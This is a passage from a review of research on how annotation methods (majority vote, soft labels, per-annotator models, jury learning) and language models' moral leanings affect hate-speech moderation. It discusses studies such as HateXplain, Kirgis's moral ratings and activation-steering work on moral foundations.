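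A soft-label model's score estimates the share of annotators who would flag the post. In the first example, the scores would be about 0.48 for one pool and 0.32 for the other. Soft labels neither widen nor remove this 16-point gap, and they can't correct an unbalanced pool. A threshold of 0.5 also brings back majority rule, because the model then flags a post only if it predicts that more than half of the annotators would.

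Soft labels record how many people flagged a post but not who they were. Per-annotator models also keep track of who gave each label. A shared network converts the text into numbers that represent its content, and a small output layer for each annotator, called a *head*, predicts that person's label from those numbers. Each label trains the shared network and the head for the annotator who gave it.

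If all three heads always gave the same prediction, the loss in the last row would be three times the soft-label loss, so any gain has to come from learning how annotators differ. These differences can be learned, since Ren and colleagues predicted moral labels much better when they told their model which annotator gave each label.

Heads need many labels from each annotator. A platform with thousands of annotators who each label a few posts can instead represent each annotator as a short list of learned numbers, called an *embedding*, and feed it into one network together with the text. Xu and Jurgens explain that this lets the model apply what it learns from one annotator to similar ones. Both methods produce many predicted labels per post, which the platform still has to combine. Averaging them all roughly reproduces a soft label.

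### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) lets a model's operator choose whose predicted judgments count. The training data contained 107,620 social media comments. Five people rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4, and each of the 17,280 annotators rated at least 20 comments. The model predicts how any annotator in the data would rate a comment, using the text and the annotator's identity and traits such as gender, race and politics. It is trained to minimize the squared error of these predictions.

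To judge a new comment, the operator describes the jury, for instance six conservatives and six liberals. The system draws 12 real annotators who fit the description, predicts each one's rating and takes the average. It repeats the draw 100 times and uses the median of the 100 averages, so a few unusual juries have little effect. It also reports how many juries would have decided differently.

The predictions differed from individual annotators' ratings by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everybody. For Black annotators, the errors were 0.65 and 1.12, respectively. A version of the model that was given people's groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from people's individual rating histories rather than their race, gender or politics.

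Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 volunteer moderators, mostly from Discord and Reddit, to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. The standard classifier's annotators were 74 percent white, and the moderators' juries had 2.9 times their share of non-white members. On average, these juries reversed 13.6 percent of the standard classifier's decisions. Annotators had disagreed more about the reversed comments than about the others.

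The reversals suggest that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts were better. The baseline was a different kind of model rather than a jury that mirrored the original annotators, so part of the 13.6 percent could come from the change of model.

### Choosing a jury by moral values

The toxicity data that Gordon and colleagues used do not record annotators' moral values, but the method works with any trait that a dataset includes. Using it with moral values would require every annotator to fill in a moral questionnaire, with added items on liberty, as well as label posts.

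The operator would then use the scores to assign seats. One design reserves two of the 12 seats for each of the six concerns and fills them with people who score in the top fifth on that concern. Another matches the mix of moral profiles among the platform's users, which requires surveying the users too.

An invented post from the curfew dispute reads, "Kids who ignore a curfew need the belt, not a hearing." Suppose the model predicts an average rating of 0.8 from jurors who put authority first and 1.4 from jurors who put care first, and the platform flags anything above 1. A jury with nine authority seats and three care seats gives an average of 0.95, so the post stays up. With seven authority seats and five care seats, the average is 1.05 and the post comes down.

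Gordon and colleagues' system can search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, which in this case is two seats. An operator could run that search on posts with different moral appeals to find out which kind of post gets verdicts that depend most on who is judging.

Three existing datasets have part of what this requires:

- D3CODE has both moral scores and offensiveness ratings, roughly 25 or more from each participant, which is similar to the minimum in the jury-learning data. Spread over 21 countries, though, the participants would leave few people for some seats.
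- Li and colleagues have 150 harm ratings from each annotator, but their 100 annotators are too few for drawing many different juries.
- Trager and colleagues surveyed their annotators' psychological traits before the labelling began, but there were only five annotators.

The labels must also cover enough posts that make each kind of moral appeal. Otherwise the model has to use ratings of quite different posts to predict how a juror who values authority would treat a post about liberty.

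Moral scores are better suited to choosing jurors than to predicting their labels, since the scores alone would probably not predict a juror's labels well. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which the winning team found that examples of an annotator's past labels improved predictions a great deal and demographic details hardly at all. Some teams with smaller models did benefit from nationality and ethnicity. The competition did not test moral scores, but the earlier finding that traits explain little of people's harm ratings also suggests that the scores would be weak predictors.

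### The HateXplain study

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compares majority vote, soft labels and per-annotator heads on HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7 percent of the training posts. In 405 of the 950 disputed test posts (42.6 percent), all the votes were for hate speech or offensive, so the annotators disagreed only about how bad the post was.

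Muhumuza and colleagues think that annotators disagree because they draw the line between offence and hatred in different places. Careless reading could also explain the disagreement. The researchers could check this because HateXplain's annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58.2 percent of the pairs who labelled the same post differently, at least half of the words highlighted by either person were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Annotators who had misread the post would probably have overlapped less.

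Disagreement over whether a post is "hate speech" or "offensive" matters most to a platform that removes the first and allows the second. A platform that flags both would treat those 405 posts the same way whichever of the two labels they received. It would care more about the other 545 disputed posts, where at least one annotator chose "normal".

All three models were versions of BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification. The soft-label model used KL divergence as its loss, which differs from the soft-label loss in the earlier table only by an amount that training cannot change. The third model had a head for each of the 106 annotators with at least 50 training posts, and it classified new posts by averaging the probabilities from all the heads.

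| Result on the test posts | Majority vote | Soft labels | Per-annotator heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy, agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Gap between agreed and disputed | 22.2 points | 22.5 points | 28.1 points |
| Accuracy, disputed posts labelled offensive | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
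| Accuracy, hate-or-offensive disputes | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Average confidence when wrong on these | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Soft labels made no significant difference to accuracy on any kind of disputed post. The per-annotator model was the most accurate on agreed posts and the least accurate on disputed ones, so the accuracy gap between the two grew from 22 to 28 points. Overall accuracy was about 69 percent for every model, so it doesn't show these differences.

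The gain was in *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When wrong about a hate-or-offensive dispute, the majority-vote model gave its answer an average probability of 0.71, compared with 0.495 for the per-annotator model. Lower confidence could help a platform that sends uncertain posts to human reviewers. But the figures cover only wrong answers, and if the model's confidence is just as low when it is right, it doesn't help reviewers find mistakes.

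Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no training method can repair the damage and that annotation has to change. Annotators should grade harm on a scale, and annotator pools should include the communities under discussion. The accuracy figures support this conclusion less strongly than they seem to, because the majority label counted as the correct answer for every test post, even when the vote was two to one.

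Suppose 60 percent of all possible annotators would call a post hate speech and 40 percent would call it offensive. When three of them split two to one, the majority chooses "hate speech" 60 percent of the time. Even a model that knew the true shares would therefore be right about at most 60 percent of such split votes. The three models scored between 55 and 61 percent on the hate-or-offensive disputes. Much of the 22-point gap may come from which annotators happened to vote, which no model could predict.

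The comparison also put the per-annotator model at a disadvantage. It averaged the predicted opinions of 106 people, while the answer key came from three particular people, and averaging discards information about who disagrees. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge this and name jury learning as the natural next test, but they could not run it because HateXplain has no demographic data on its annotators.

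Having only three annotators per post also made it impossible to tell a difference in values from one person's slip. Slips are common. Research that Xu and Jurgens cite found that people gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. The study covers one dataset and one kind of model, and it did not test the annotation changes it recommends.

### Results that favour pluralistic methods

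*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) made a similar comparison but also scored the models on how well they predicted disagreement. Its data are 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the dialect judged whether each comment was sexist, and they disagreed on 34.1 percent of the comments. The three training methods were again about equally good at predicting the majority label.

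The models differed slightly in how well they predicted the share of annotators who would call a comment sexist. The average error was 25.4 percentage points with majority labels, 24.3 with soft labels and 23.5 with one head per annotator. Soft labels usually made the predictions more accurate on disputed comments but less accurate on unanimous ones, as if the model had become less certain about all comments.

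No method reliably identified the disputed comments. Given one disputed and one unanimous comment, the best model picked out the disputed one 67 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for a simple model based on word counts. The calibration gain in the HateXplain study therefore calls for caution, since confidence may have dropped on undisputed posts too.

Bazaid and Zubiaga also found that GPT-5.6 Terra, a general language model, matched the majority labels slightly better than the trained classifiers did, but called too many comments sexist. They sorted 89 comments that the model had wrongly flagged and the classifiers had not. The largest category, with 35 comments, was religious or modesty advice, such as telling another woman that the hijab is an obligation and not a choice. All three annotators had seen no sexism in 23 of the 35.

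Such advice arguably appeals to sanctity or authority, although nobody labelled it for either. The classifiers learned from annotators who shared the commenters' country and dialect, and judged these comments as those annotators did. This could mean that the general model has a moral value skew that local labels can remedy. But one person did the sorting, and it covered only errors, so it does not show what share of all religious advice the model flagged.

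*Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gain for soft labels, using 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. With one language model, soft labels raised macro-F1 from 48.6 to 72.3 out of 100. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts, so both classes count equally even though hateful posts are rare.

That gain is over a weak baseline. About 91 percent of the posts are harmless, so a model that never flagged anything would score about 47.8. The majority-vote model had hardly learned to flag at all, and a better-trained one might have closed much of the gap. On abusive messages to chatbots, soft labels raised one model's score from 45.1 to 57.7 but lowered another's from 61.2 to 49.0.

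The competition that Leonardelli and colleagues report gives better support for modelling individual annotators. All three top teams first predicted each annotator's label, then used those predictions to calculate the share of annotators choosing each label. Some gains were small. On the irony data, which had 506 annotators, the winner got 28.9 percent of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6 percent for always guessing the most frequent label. None of the four tasks involved hate speech. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so a platform that hires new annotators could not count on the same results.

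Pluralistic methods tend to predict individuals' judgments and vote shares better than majority-vote models do, though sometimes only slightly, and they predict the majority's verdict about equally well. Which method performs better depends largely on which of these the researchers measure, so the findings conflict less than they seem to. None of the experiments compared flag rates for different moral appeals, so whether any of these methods reduces moral value skew is still unknown.

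### Disagreement within a community

One objection is that a juror cannot represent a community whose members disagree. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied reclaimed slurs, insults that some of their targets now use among themselves out of friendship or pride. They chose 100 posts for each of three words: the n-word, an anti-gay slur and a sexist insult. Each word had six to nine annotators, 21 in all, from a community that has reclaimed it. They judged whether a moderation model should report each post as hate speech, first assuming that the author belonged to the community and then that the author did not.

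Agreement was low. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it was between 0.17 and 0.20 for reporting a post by a community member. It never rose above 0.33, even for the simpler question of whether the post used the word in a derogatory way. In interviews, people traced their views to where they grew up and who their friends were. One trans interviewee did not use the anti-gay slur because it seemed to belong to gay men who are not trans.

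Chance and colleagues also compared the annotators with the toxicity scorer Perspective. For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's scores differed from the share of annotators who would report the post by an average of 0.14 if the author was an outsider and 0.42 if the author was a community member. A tool that scores only the text will tend to treat Black users' own language as an attack on them, and a jury shown only the text would also have to guess who wrote it.

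The study was small and did not aim to be representative. Its participants came from networks for AI researchers and received no training. They saw neither the author nor the conversation, so some of their disagreement probably came from missing context rather than different attitudes. Still, Suvarna and colleagues found only moderate agreement (0.30 to 0.47) with a much larger group of annotators, so the problem is not limited to reclaimed slurs.

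Gordon and colleagues reply that jury learning models individuals, not groups. It draws different members of a group each time and shows the operator how much their judgments vary. This avoids what Xu and Jurgens call the ecological fallacy, inferring a person's judgment from their group's average. But the system must still produce one verdict, and using the median jury's verdict overrides the members who disagree with it.

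A jury chosen by moral values would have the same difficulty, since people with similar moral profiles were not much more likely to agree in D3CODE. A jury with two seats for "people who value authority" could therefore reach quite different verdicts depending on who filled them. An operator would need more seats for each value, or at least to report how often the verdict changed when different jurors were drawn.

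### Who chooses the jury

A jury reflects the preferences of whoever selects it. Gordon and colleagues admit that an operator could leave out a relevant group, on purpose or by oversight, and that a jury of racists would produce a racist model. A company could also blame its jury for unpopular decisions.

They answer that majority vote also has a jury, made up of whoever happened to label the data, which nobody chose or can easily inspect. They recommend publishing the jury's composition, letting affected users challenge it, and offering a public version of the tool so that anyone can try other juries. They also insist that the company remains responsible for what its classifier does.

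This is a good argument for openness, but it does not settle which values a jury should represent. A jury that represented every outlook in proportion would include people with racist beliefs, whom Sap and colleagues found lenient towards racist posts. A platform that bans racism has a reason to exclude them. This reasoning is harder to apply to people who value authority or sanctity, because someone who values obedience may read a harsh post about discipline more accurately than others do, or may excuse it.

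Gordon and colleagues suggest changing the jury with the subject, for example by adding women when a comment concerns women, because they know more about the harm. But if a platform filled the jury with people who value sanctity whenever a post appealed to sanctity, it would be adding people who share the writer's outlook rather than people the post might hurt. For moral appeals, using the same jury for every kind of post seems safer, because differences in flag rates then can't come from a change of judges.

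### What labelling costs the annotators

Members of targeted groups who label hate speech have to read attacks on themselves. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting such annotators but consider this a serious burden. They call for fair pay, voluntary participation with clear warnings about the content, mental-health support, and care about who gets to speak for a community. Chance and colleagues let participants withdraw at any time and encouraged breaks over about two weeks of work. Only 21 of the 54 people who signed up completed the task, though the researchers do not say how many left because of the material.

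Jury learning can ease this burden, because the model predicts a juror's judgment on new posts without showing them to the juror. The predictions still depend on the juror's earlier labels and go out of date as language and opinions change, so someone has to keep labelling. Annotators should also know before they agree to take part that votes will effectively be cast in their name on posts they have never read.

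Assembling a varied jury also creates a privacy risk because it requires personal data about annotators. Gordon and colleagues warn that an attacker might recover details such as an annotator's sexual orientation. Moral questionnaires would add people's views on religion, sex and obedience to that data. The researchers suggest telling annotators about the risk and using *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to make individual records hard to reconstruct. The noise would probably reduce accuracy most for people with rare combinations of traits, whose judgments a majority vote already tends to discard.

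## Models' own moral weights and their flag decisions

A general language model that was never trained on moderation labels may still have moral leanings that affect which posts it flags. Researchers have measured such leanings in several ways. The most direct test would compare how often a moderator model flags posts with different moral appeals. Nobody appears to have published this test, though two studies from 2026 come close.

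### Moral labels on flagged posts

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions*, ran OpenAI's moderation model on 726,566 X posts about the 2024 US presidential election, published in the five weeks around election day. The model flagged 110,413 of them (15.2 percent), mostly for harassment. The researchers then used a second model, MoralBERT, to detect the five original moral concerns, but only in the flagged posts.

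The results therefore show how many flagged posts appeal to care, while a test for skew needs to know how many care posts the model flagged. Getting from one to the other takes a number that the study does not have:

flag rate of care posts = (care share of flagged posts × overall flag rate) / care share of all posts

The model flagged 36.8 percent of the right-leaning posts about immigration, and 34.2 percent of those flagged posts had the care label. If 20 percent of all right-leaning immigration posts appeal to care, the model flagged 63 percent of the care posts and 30 percent of the rest. If half of them appeal to care, it flagged 25 percent of the care posts and 48 percent of the rest. The published figures are therefore consistent with the model flagging care posts either more or less often than other posts.

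Running MoralBERT on the other 616,153 posts would supply the missing number, but topic would still confound the comparison. The model flagged 57.8 percent of posts about violent crime but only 5.2 percent of those about climate change. Cao and colleagues suspect that descriptions of violence, rather than hostility, triggered many of the flags on crime and war posts. If so, the model may be too strict with some appeals to care, because people often make them by describing an injury. Nearly half of the flagged posts about violent crime had the harm label, which marks that kind of appeal.

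Ferrara (2026), in *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*, used the open model Phi-4 to find hate speech in Singaporean comments about groups such as migrant workers and LGBTQ people, and then to label the moral concerns in the hateful comments. As a check, Ferrara also counted words from a moral dictionary. The table gives the percentage of hateful English comments in which each method found each concern. A comment can have more than one concern.

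| Concern | Phi-4 | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 16 | 23 |
| Fairness | 23 | 15 |
| Loyalty | 51 | 22 |
| Authority | 27 | 16 |
| Sanctity | 55 | 24 |

As in the election study, nobody labelled the moral concerns in the harmless comments. Trager and colleagues found that hateful posts rarely lack moral language, so high percentages are to be expected. Phi-4 also decided both which comments were hateful and which moral concerns they expressed. If it associates disgust with hatred, that could have raised the number of comments it called hateful and the number it labelled sanctity.

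Care is the most common label among flagged election posts about immigration and the economy, but Phi-4 found it least often in the Singaporean comments. The labelling methods differ, and OpenAI's model screened mainly for harassment and violence, while Phi-4 screened for hatred of groups. Even an impartial moderator would flag posts with different moral language if its policy changed.

Models also disagree about what to flag. Ferrara gave eight open models 211 difficult comments that people had already judged. Gemma-2-9B found 84 percent of the hateful ones and Mistral-Small-24B found 25 percent. With differences that large, a skew in one model would be weak evidence of a skew in another.

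### How models rate moral violations

Most of the other evidence comes from asking models moral questions. Kirgis used 116 one-sentence scenarios that other researchers had already put to a nationally representative sample of Americans. Most describe a violation of one of the six concerns, including liberty. In one authority scenario, a girl ignores her father's orders and takes the car after her curfew. In one liberty scenario, a man tells his fiancée to switch to his political party. A few scenarios, included for comparison, describe someone who breaks only a social norm, for example by refusing to replace an old rotary phone.

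Twenty-one models from six companies rated each scenario from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). For most models, Kirgis averaged ten answers to each question. The xAI models and most of the OpenAI models provide probabilities for their answers, so for these Kirgis averaged the three most likely answers, weighted by probability.

Kirgis then calculated the gap between each company's models and the human sample for each concern:

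gap = (1/n) × Σ (model rating − average human rating)

The sum runs over the n scenarios for that concern. Suppose people gave three loyalty scenarios average ratings of 2.6, 2.0 and 1.7, and a model rated them 1.9, 1.8 and 1.1. The differences are −0.7, −0.2 and −0.6, so the gap, which is their average, is −0.5. A negative gap means that the model rates such violations as less serious than people do.

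On average, models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The gap was largest for loyalty, especially among OpenAI's models. Kirgis suggests this is because loyalty often conflicts with honesty in these scenarios, and companies train their models to be honest. Models and people still ranked the scenarios in roughly the same order.

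At almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings. They gave less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI stayed closer to the human average. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and it is unknown whether the trend has continued. Kirgis had only one human sample for comparison and could not tell which stage of training produced the gaps.

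### What the ratings would predict for flags

How these ratings would affect moderation depends on how the model uses them. It might be less likely to flag harsh wording when it rates the cause as serious. A furious post about disobedient teenagers would then be more likely to be flagged than an equally furious post about injured ones. The model would also flag more appeals to authority, loyalty and sanctity, and fewer appeals to care, fairness and liberty.

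Bazaid and Zubiaga found that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly called some religious and modesty advice sexist. That fits this pattern, but it is weak evidence because they looked only at the model's errors.

A model might instead confuse the seriousness of what a post describes with the seriousness of the post itself. It would then do the reverse, flagging more posts that complain of cruelty, unfairness or coercion and fewer that complain of disobedience. The flags on crime posts in the election study could be an example. The ratings give a reason to expect a skew against liberty only if models make this mistake, and they would then also flag more appeals to care and fairness. Neither possibility produces a model that is strict with both liberty and authority but lenient with care and fairness.

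The liberty ratings are also a poor match for much political speech. Telling a fiancée how to vote is one person controlling another, whereas posts about liberty often concern taxes, police or public health rules. Iyer and colleagues found that people's views on economic and lifestyle liberty were only weakly related, so a model's view of a controlling fiancé may be a poor guide to how it views someone angry about taxes.

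The ratings may also have no effect on flag decisions. A model can apply a policy against threats by checking whether the post threatens someone, without deciding how wrong disobedience is. Vague policy terms such as "degrading" leave more room for the model's own judgment.

### Whether test scores predict behaviour

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested whether models' questionnaire answers match their behaviour in related tasks. They gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and the five original moral concerns. The models also wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and gave advice on everyday moral dilemmas. GPT-4o judged whether the advice upheld the concern at stake. For example, advice not to oppose an authority figure counted as support for authority.

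For sexism and racism, models with low scores on the questionnaires tended to show more bias in the tasks. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but filled letters for women with phrases like "her warm and generous spirit". For sanctity, questionnaire scores had at best a weak positive relationship with the advice.

One model could not follow the task instructions, which left 16. With a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It also tested advice rather than moderation. Jung, Lutz and colleagues suggest that a blunt questionnaire item such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers caution that companies have trained into their models, while a request for a reference letter does not. Hateful posts probably trigger that caution too, so questionnaires might predict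 flags better than they predict letters.

The answers were not very stable either. When the order of the answer options was reversed, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 percent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28 percent on the racism one. Rewording the items had less effect, and most models were about as consistent as people. Posts often contain emotional images or stories that have no bearing on the moral judgment. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that adding such material changed models' moral judgments by 30 percent or more in some cases.

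Kirgis used concrete scenarios, which are closer to moderation than abstract questionnaire items. But Kirgis also cites earlier research that found that models' answers to the two kinds of test were inconsistent. The ratings are therefore useful for choosing which appeals to test first, but they are a poor substitute for testing them.

Moral profiles also vary with the type of model and the prompt. Jung, Lutz and colleagues cite research in which BERT-type models stressed moral norms usually associated with conservative views, the opposite of what Kirgis found in chatbots. Many trained moderation classifiers are BERT-type models, so Kirgis's results may not apply to them. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), an early study of chatbots, scored models from 0 to 5 on each of five concerns with a 30-item questionnaire and examined how prompts could change a model's moral reasoning.

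### Moral concerns inside a model

Another way to study a model's moral weights is to look at its internal calculations. As a language model processes a text, each layer converts the text into a long list of numbers called *activations*. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, searched the activations of 14 open models for the five original concerns. They used about 200 short scenarios per concern and calculated, for example:

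authority direction = average activations for authority scenarios − average activations for contrasting scenarios

A new text gets a high authority score if its activations point in this direction. Yu and colleagues tested the scores on Reddit comments that people had labelled. In all seven models that had not been trained to follow instructions, the scores separated moral comments from a baseline for all five concerns, though in the weakest cases they were only slightly better than guessing. Authority was the easiest concern to separate and loyalty the hardest.

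Training the models to follow instructions changed these patterns differently across models. Care became more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B, and sanctity became more distinct in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, all five concerns became less distinct. If this training causes a skew in moderation, the skew probably differs between model families too.

The researchers then added or subtracted a multiple of one direction from a model's activations while it answered a moral questionnaire. Adding the authority direction made the model endorse authority more, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The change in endorsement was nearly proportional to the amount added in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral concern. Changing the activations also shifted answers about political ideology as research on people would predict, with loyalty, authority and sanctity tied to conservatism.

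The researchers also broke the directions for moral concerns into narrower parts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes activations as a combination of a few features. In one Llama model, the care direction split into separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress. In 17 of 20 cases, changing the ten features that best matched a concern moved the questionnaire answers more than changing that concern's whole direction.

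This is good evidence that representations of moral concerns affect what a model answers. But it comes only from questionnaires, and the models' flags may not follow their questionnaire answers. A distinct authority direction may also mean only that the model recognises the subject, as an annotator can recognise an appeal to authority without agreeing with it.

The same technique would work with flag scores. Researchers could weaken the features for physical suffering and check whether a moderator model stops flagging harmless posts that describe injuries. They could also strengthen the authority direction and check whether scores fall more for posts that demand obedience than for equally harsh posts about care. No such direction exists yet for liberty, because Yu and colleagues did not include liberty in their work.

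Prompts can shift a model's answers without access to its activations. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) told 12 models to answer as if they agreed or disagreed with statements about one moral concern, such as authority or care. They then gave the models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass, an online test of political views. Endorsing authority rather than rejecting it moved the models an average of 6.8 points towards the authoritarian end of the test's social scale, which runs from −10 to 10. Endorsing care rather than rejecting it moved them 3.7 points towards the libertarian end.

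The models made no moderation decisions, and the instructions were far blunter than an ordinary content policy. The effect is still a reason to be careful with words such as "respect" or "decency" in a policy prompt, because a model could take them as instructions about which values to favour, even if the platform meant them to describe a rule.

### Values in models' explanations

Auditors can also examine the explanations that moderator models give for their verdicts. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared explanations from models and people for 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. An automatic classifier extracted the values mentioned in each explanation, and the researchers grouped them into 60 kinds. The table gives the share of all mentions for some of these kinds.

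| Value | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Ten most frequent values together | 81.6% | 35.2% |

The frequent mention of autonomy is consistent with Kirgis's result for liberty, since a model whose answers so often mention people's freedom to choose is unlikely to leave it out as a reason. Authority, loyalty and sanctity are missing from the models' ten most frequent values. This is weak evidence of bias in the models, since those values are also missing from the people's top ten, perhaps because users of this forum rarely argue in those terms.

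The models' verdicts may matter more for moderation than their explanations. The models came close to people's verdicts when nearly everyone agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. In these cases, even the best models often gave the same answer nearly every time, usually "acceptable". Majority voting similarly reduces a divided panel's views to a single verdict. A model that leans slightly towards one side on a type of borderline post can give every such post the same verdict.

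Russo and colleagues reduced the gap by changing the prompt. For each answer, they drew a random set of values, weighted by how often people cite each value on that topic, and told the model to reason from that set. Agreement with people improved by 64 percent and the diversity of values by 13 percent. The method requires a record of the values people cite on each topic. If that record comes from a forum where people rarely mention sanctity, the model will rarely be told to consider it. Explanations are also only a partial guide to decisions, because a model can cite autonomy even when autonomy didn't affect its verdict.

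An older study shows how easily models produce moral arguments for opposite verdicts. In *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content*, Guo, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024) gave eight models 2,140 subtly sexist posts and asked them to argue both that each post was sexist and that it was not, using the newer list of six moral concerns, which leaves out liberty. All eight argued both sides, even for posts they had classified as sexist. Claude 2, which the researchers tried at an earlier stage, refused to defend the posts.

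Several of the models that were better at detecting sexism relied on care and equality to condemn the posts, and on proportionality, loyalty and authority to defend them. One of the paper's examples calls motherhood a woman's "most sacred duty". A critic can say that this limits women's choices, and a defender can appeal to sanctity and loyalty to the family. A moderator model that has learned this division might flag appeals to tradition more often because it associates them with sexism, or it might accept them as an excuse. The study cannot show which, because the prompts told the models which side to argue.

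Mistral appealed to authority on both sides. It condemned some posts for denying a woman's authority over her own life, but that kind of authority is closer to liberty than to authority as the theory defines it. An auditor who only counted the moral terms in a model's explanations would misread these arguments.

GPT-4 rated the models' arguments that a post was sexist as clearer and more relevant than their arguments that it was not. After control experiments that included harmless comments, Guo and colleagues concluded that reasons for calling a comment sexist are easier to put into words, whether or not the comment is sexist. Moderator models could therefore produce more false positives if they are asked to explain why a post breaks the policy before they have decided whether it does.

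### A detector trained on moral rationales

Researchers can also train classifiers on moral labels. Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, used 7,000 Brazilian comments, half of them offensive, on politicians' Instagram posts. Two annotators marked which of the five original concerns each comment expressed and highlighted the words that showed it (the *moral rationales*).

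The classifier is a language model that gives each word a weight, called *attention*, when it builds its summary of the comment. Ordinary training rewards only correct verdicts. Vargas and colleagues added a penalty for attention that does not match the highlights:

total loss = classification loss + α × attention loss

The attention loss is the average squared difference between the attention weights and the annotator's highlights, where a highlighted word counts as 1 and any other word as 0. Suppose an annotator highlights the second and third words of a four-word comment. Weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.325. If the model splits its attention equally between the two highlighted words, the loss falls to 0.125. α sets how much the attention loss counts compared with the verdict.

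The table compares the two versions of the better model, which builds on a Portuguese language model called BERTimbau.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With moral rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.3% | 91.1% |
| Overlap with the highlighted words | 0.846 | 0.896 |
| Fairness, both comments mention the group | 0.938 | 0.930 |
| Fairness, only the harmless comment does | 0.972 | 0.969 |
| Fairness, only the hateful comment does | 0.937 | 0.920 |

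The fairness scores measure how reliably the model ranks a hateful comment above a harmless one when one or both contain a word for a group, such as "woman", "Black", "communist" or "evangelical". A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The test set had 700 comments, so the gain in accuracy amounts to six more correct verdicts. (The paper's text gives a gain of only 0.0004, which does not match its table.) All three fairness scores fell slightly. Vargas and colleagues call fairness stable, which is reasonable for differences this small, but there is no sign of improvement. The clearest benefit is that the model's attention matches people's highlights better, which may help a reviewer understand a verdict.

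None of this shows whether the method affects moral value skew. The fairness scores compare comments by the groups they mention, and a model could treat every group alike while flagging too many harmless appeals to authority. The attention penalty only influences which words the model attends to. How a word like "obey" or "traitor" affects the flag decision still depends on the hate-speech labels, so if annotators were too strict with one kind of appeal, closer attention to moral words could make the skew worse.

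The dataset has both moral labels and verdicts from people, so it could support a direct test. Researchers could train the classifier five times, each time holding back a different fifth of the comments for it to judge. They could then compare its false-positive rates for the five moral concerns, using the 3,500 harmless comments. That is probably too few comments to detect small differences, and liberty would again be missing, but the test would need no new annotation.

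Vargas and colleagues also tried GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B without any training on the comments. Adding a definition of hate speech to the prompt raised GPT-4o mini's F1 score from 0.864 to 0.893 and Llama's from 0.822 to 0.901. Asking for the moral concerns as well changed the scores by less than 0.01, with or without the definition. When the prompt described where the comments came from, asking for the moral concerns raised GPT-4o mini's score by 0.07 and lowered Llama's by 0.01.

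Ferrara avoided prompts that asked about hatred and moral concerns together, because they made models call more comments hateful. An F1 score can hide this effect when half of the test comments are offensive. On a platform where nearly all posts are harmless, even a slightly greater tendency to flag would produce many more false positives.

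## Audits of model moderators on political content

Most published audits of moderator models compare political sides, identity groups or topics. In the audits described below, researchers did not label the moral appeals in their texts, so the results provide only indirect evidence about moral value skew.

### Left-wing and right-wing personas

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model moderates differently when its prompt gives it a *persona*, or character to play. They started with 200,000 short, machine-written descriptions of people and had six open models take the Political Compass test as each one. The answers placed each persona on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

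The researchers kept only personas at the extremes of the political compass. For each model, they chose 100 from each of the four corners and, in a separate selection, 200 from the far economic left and 200 from the far economic right. They placed the personas using each model's own answers, so a persona could count as far left for one model but not for another.

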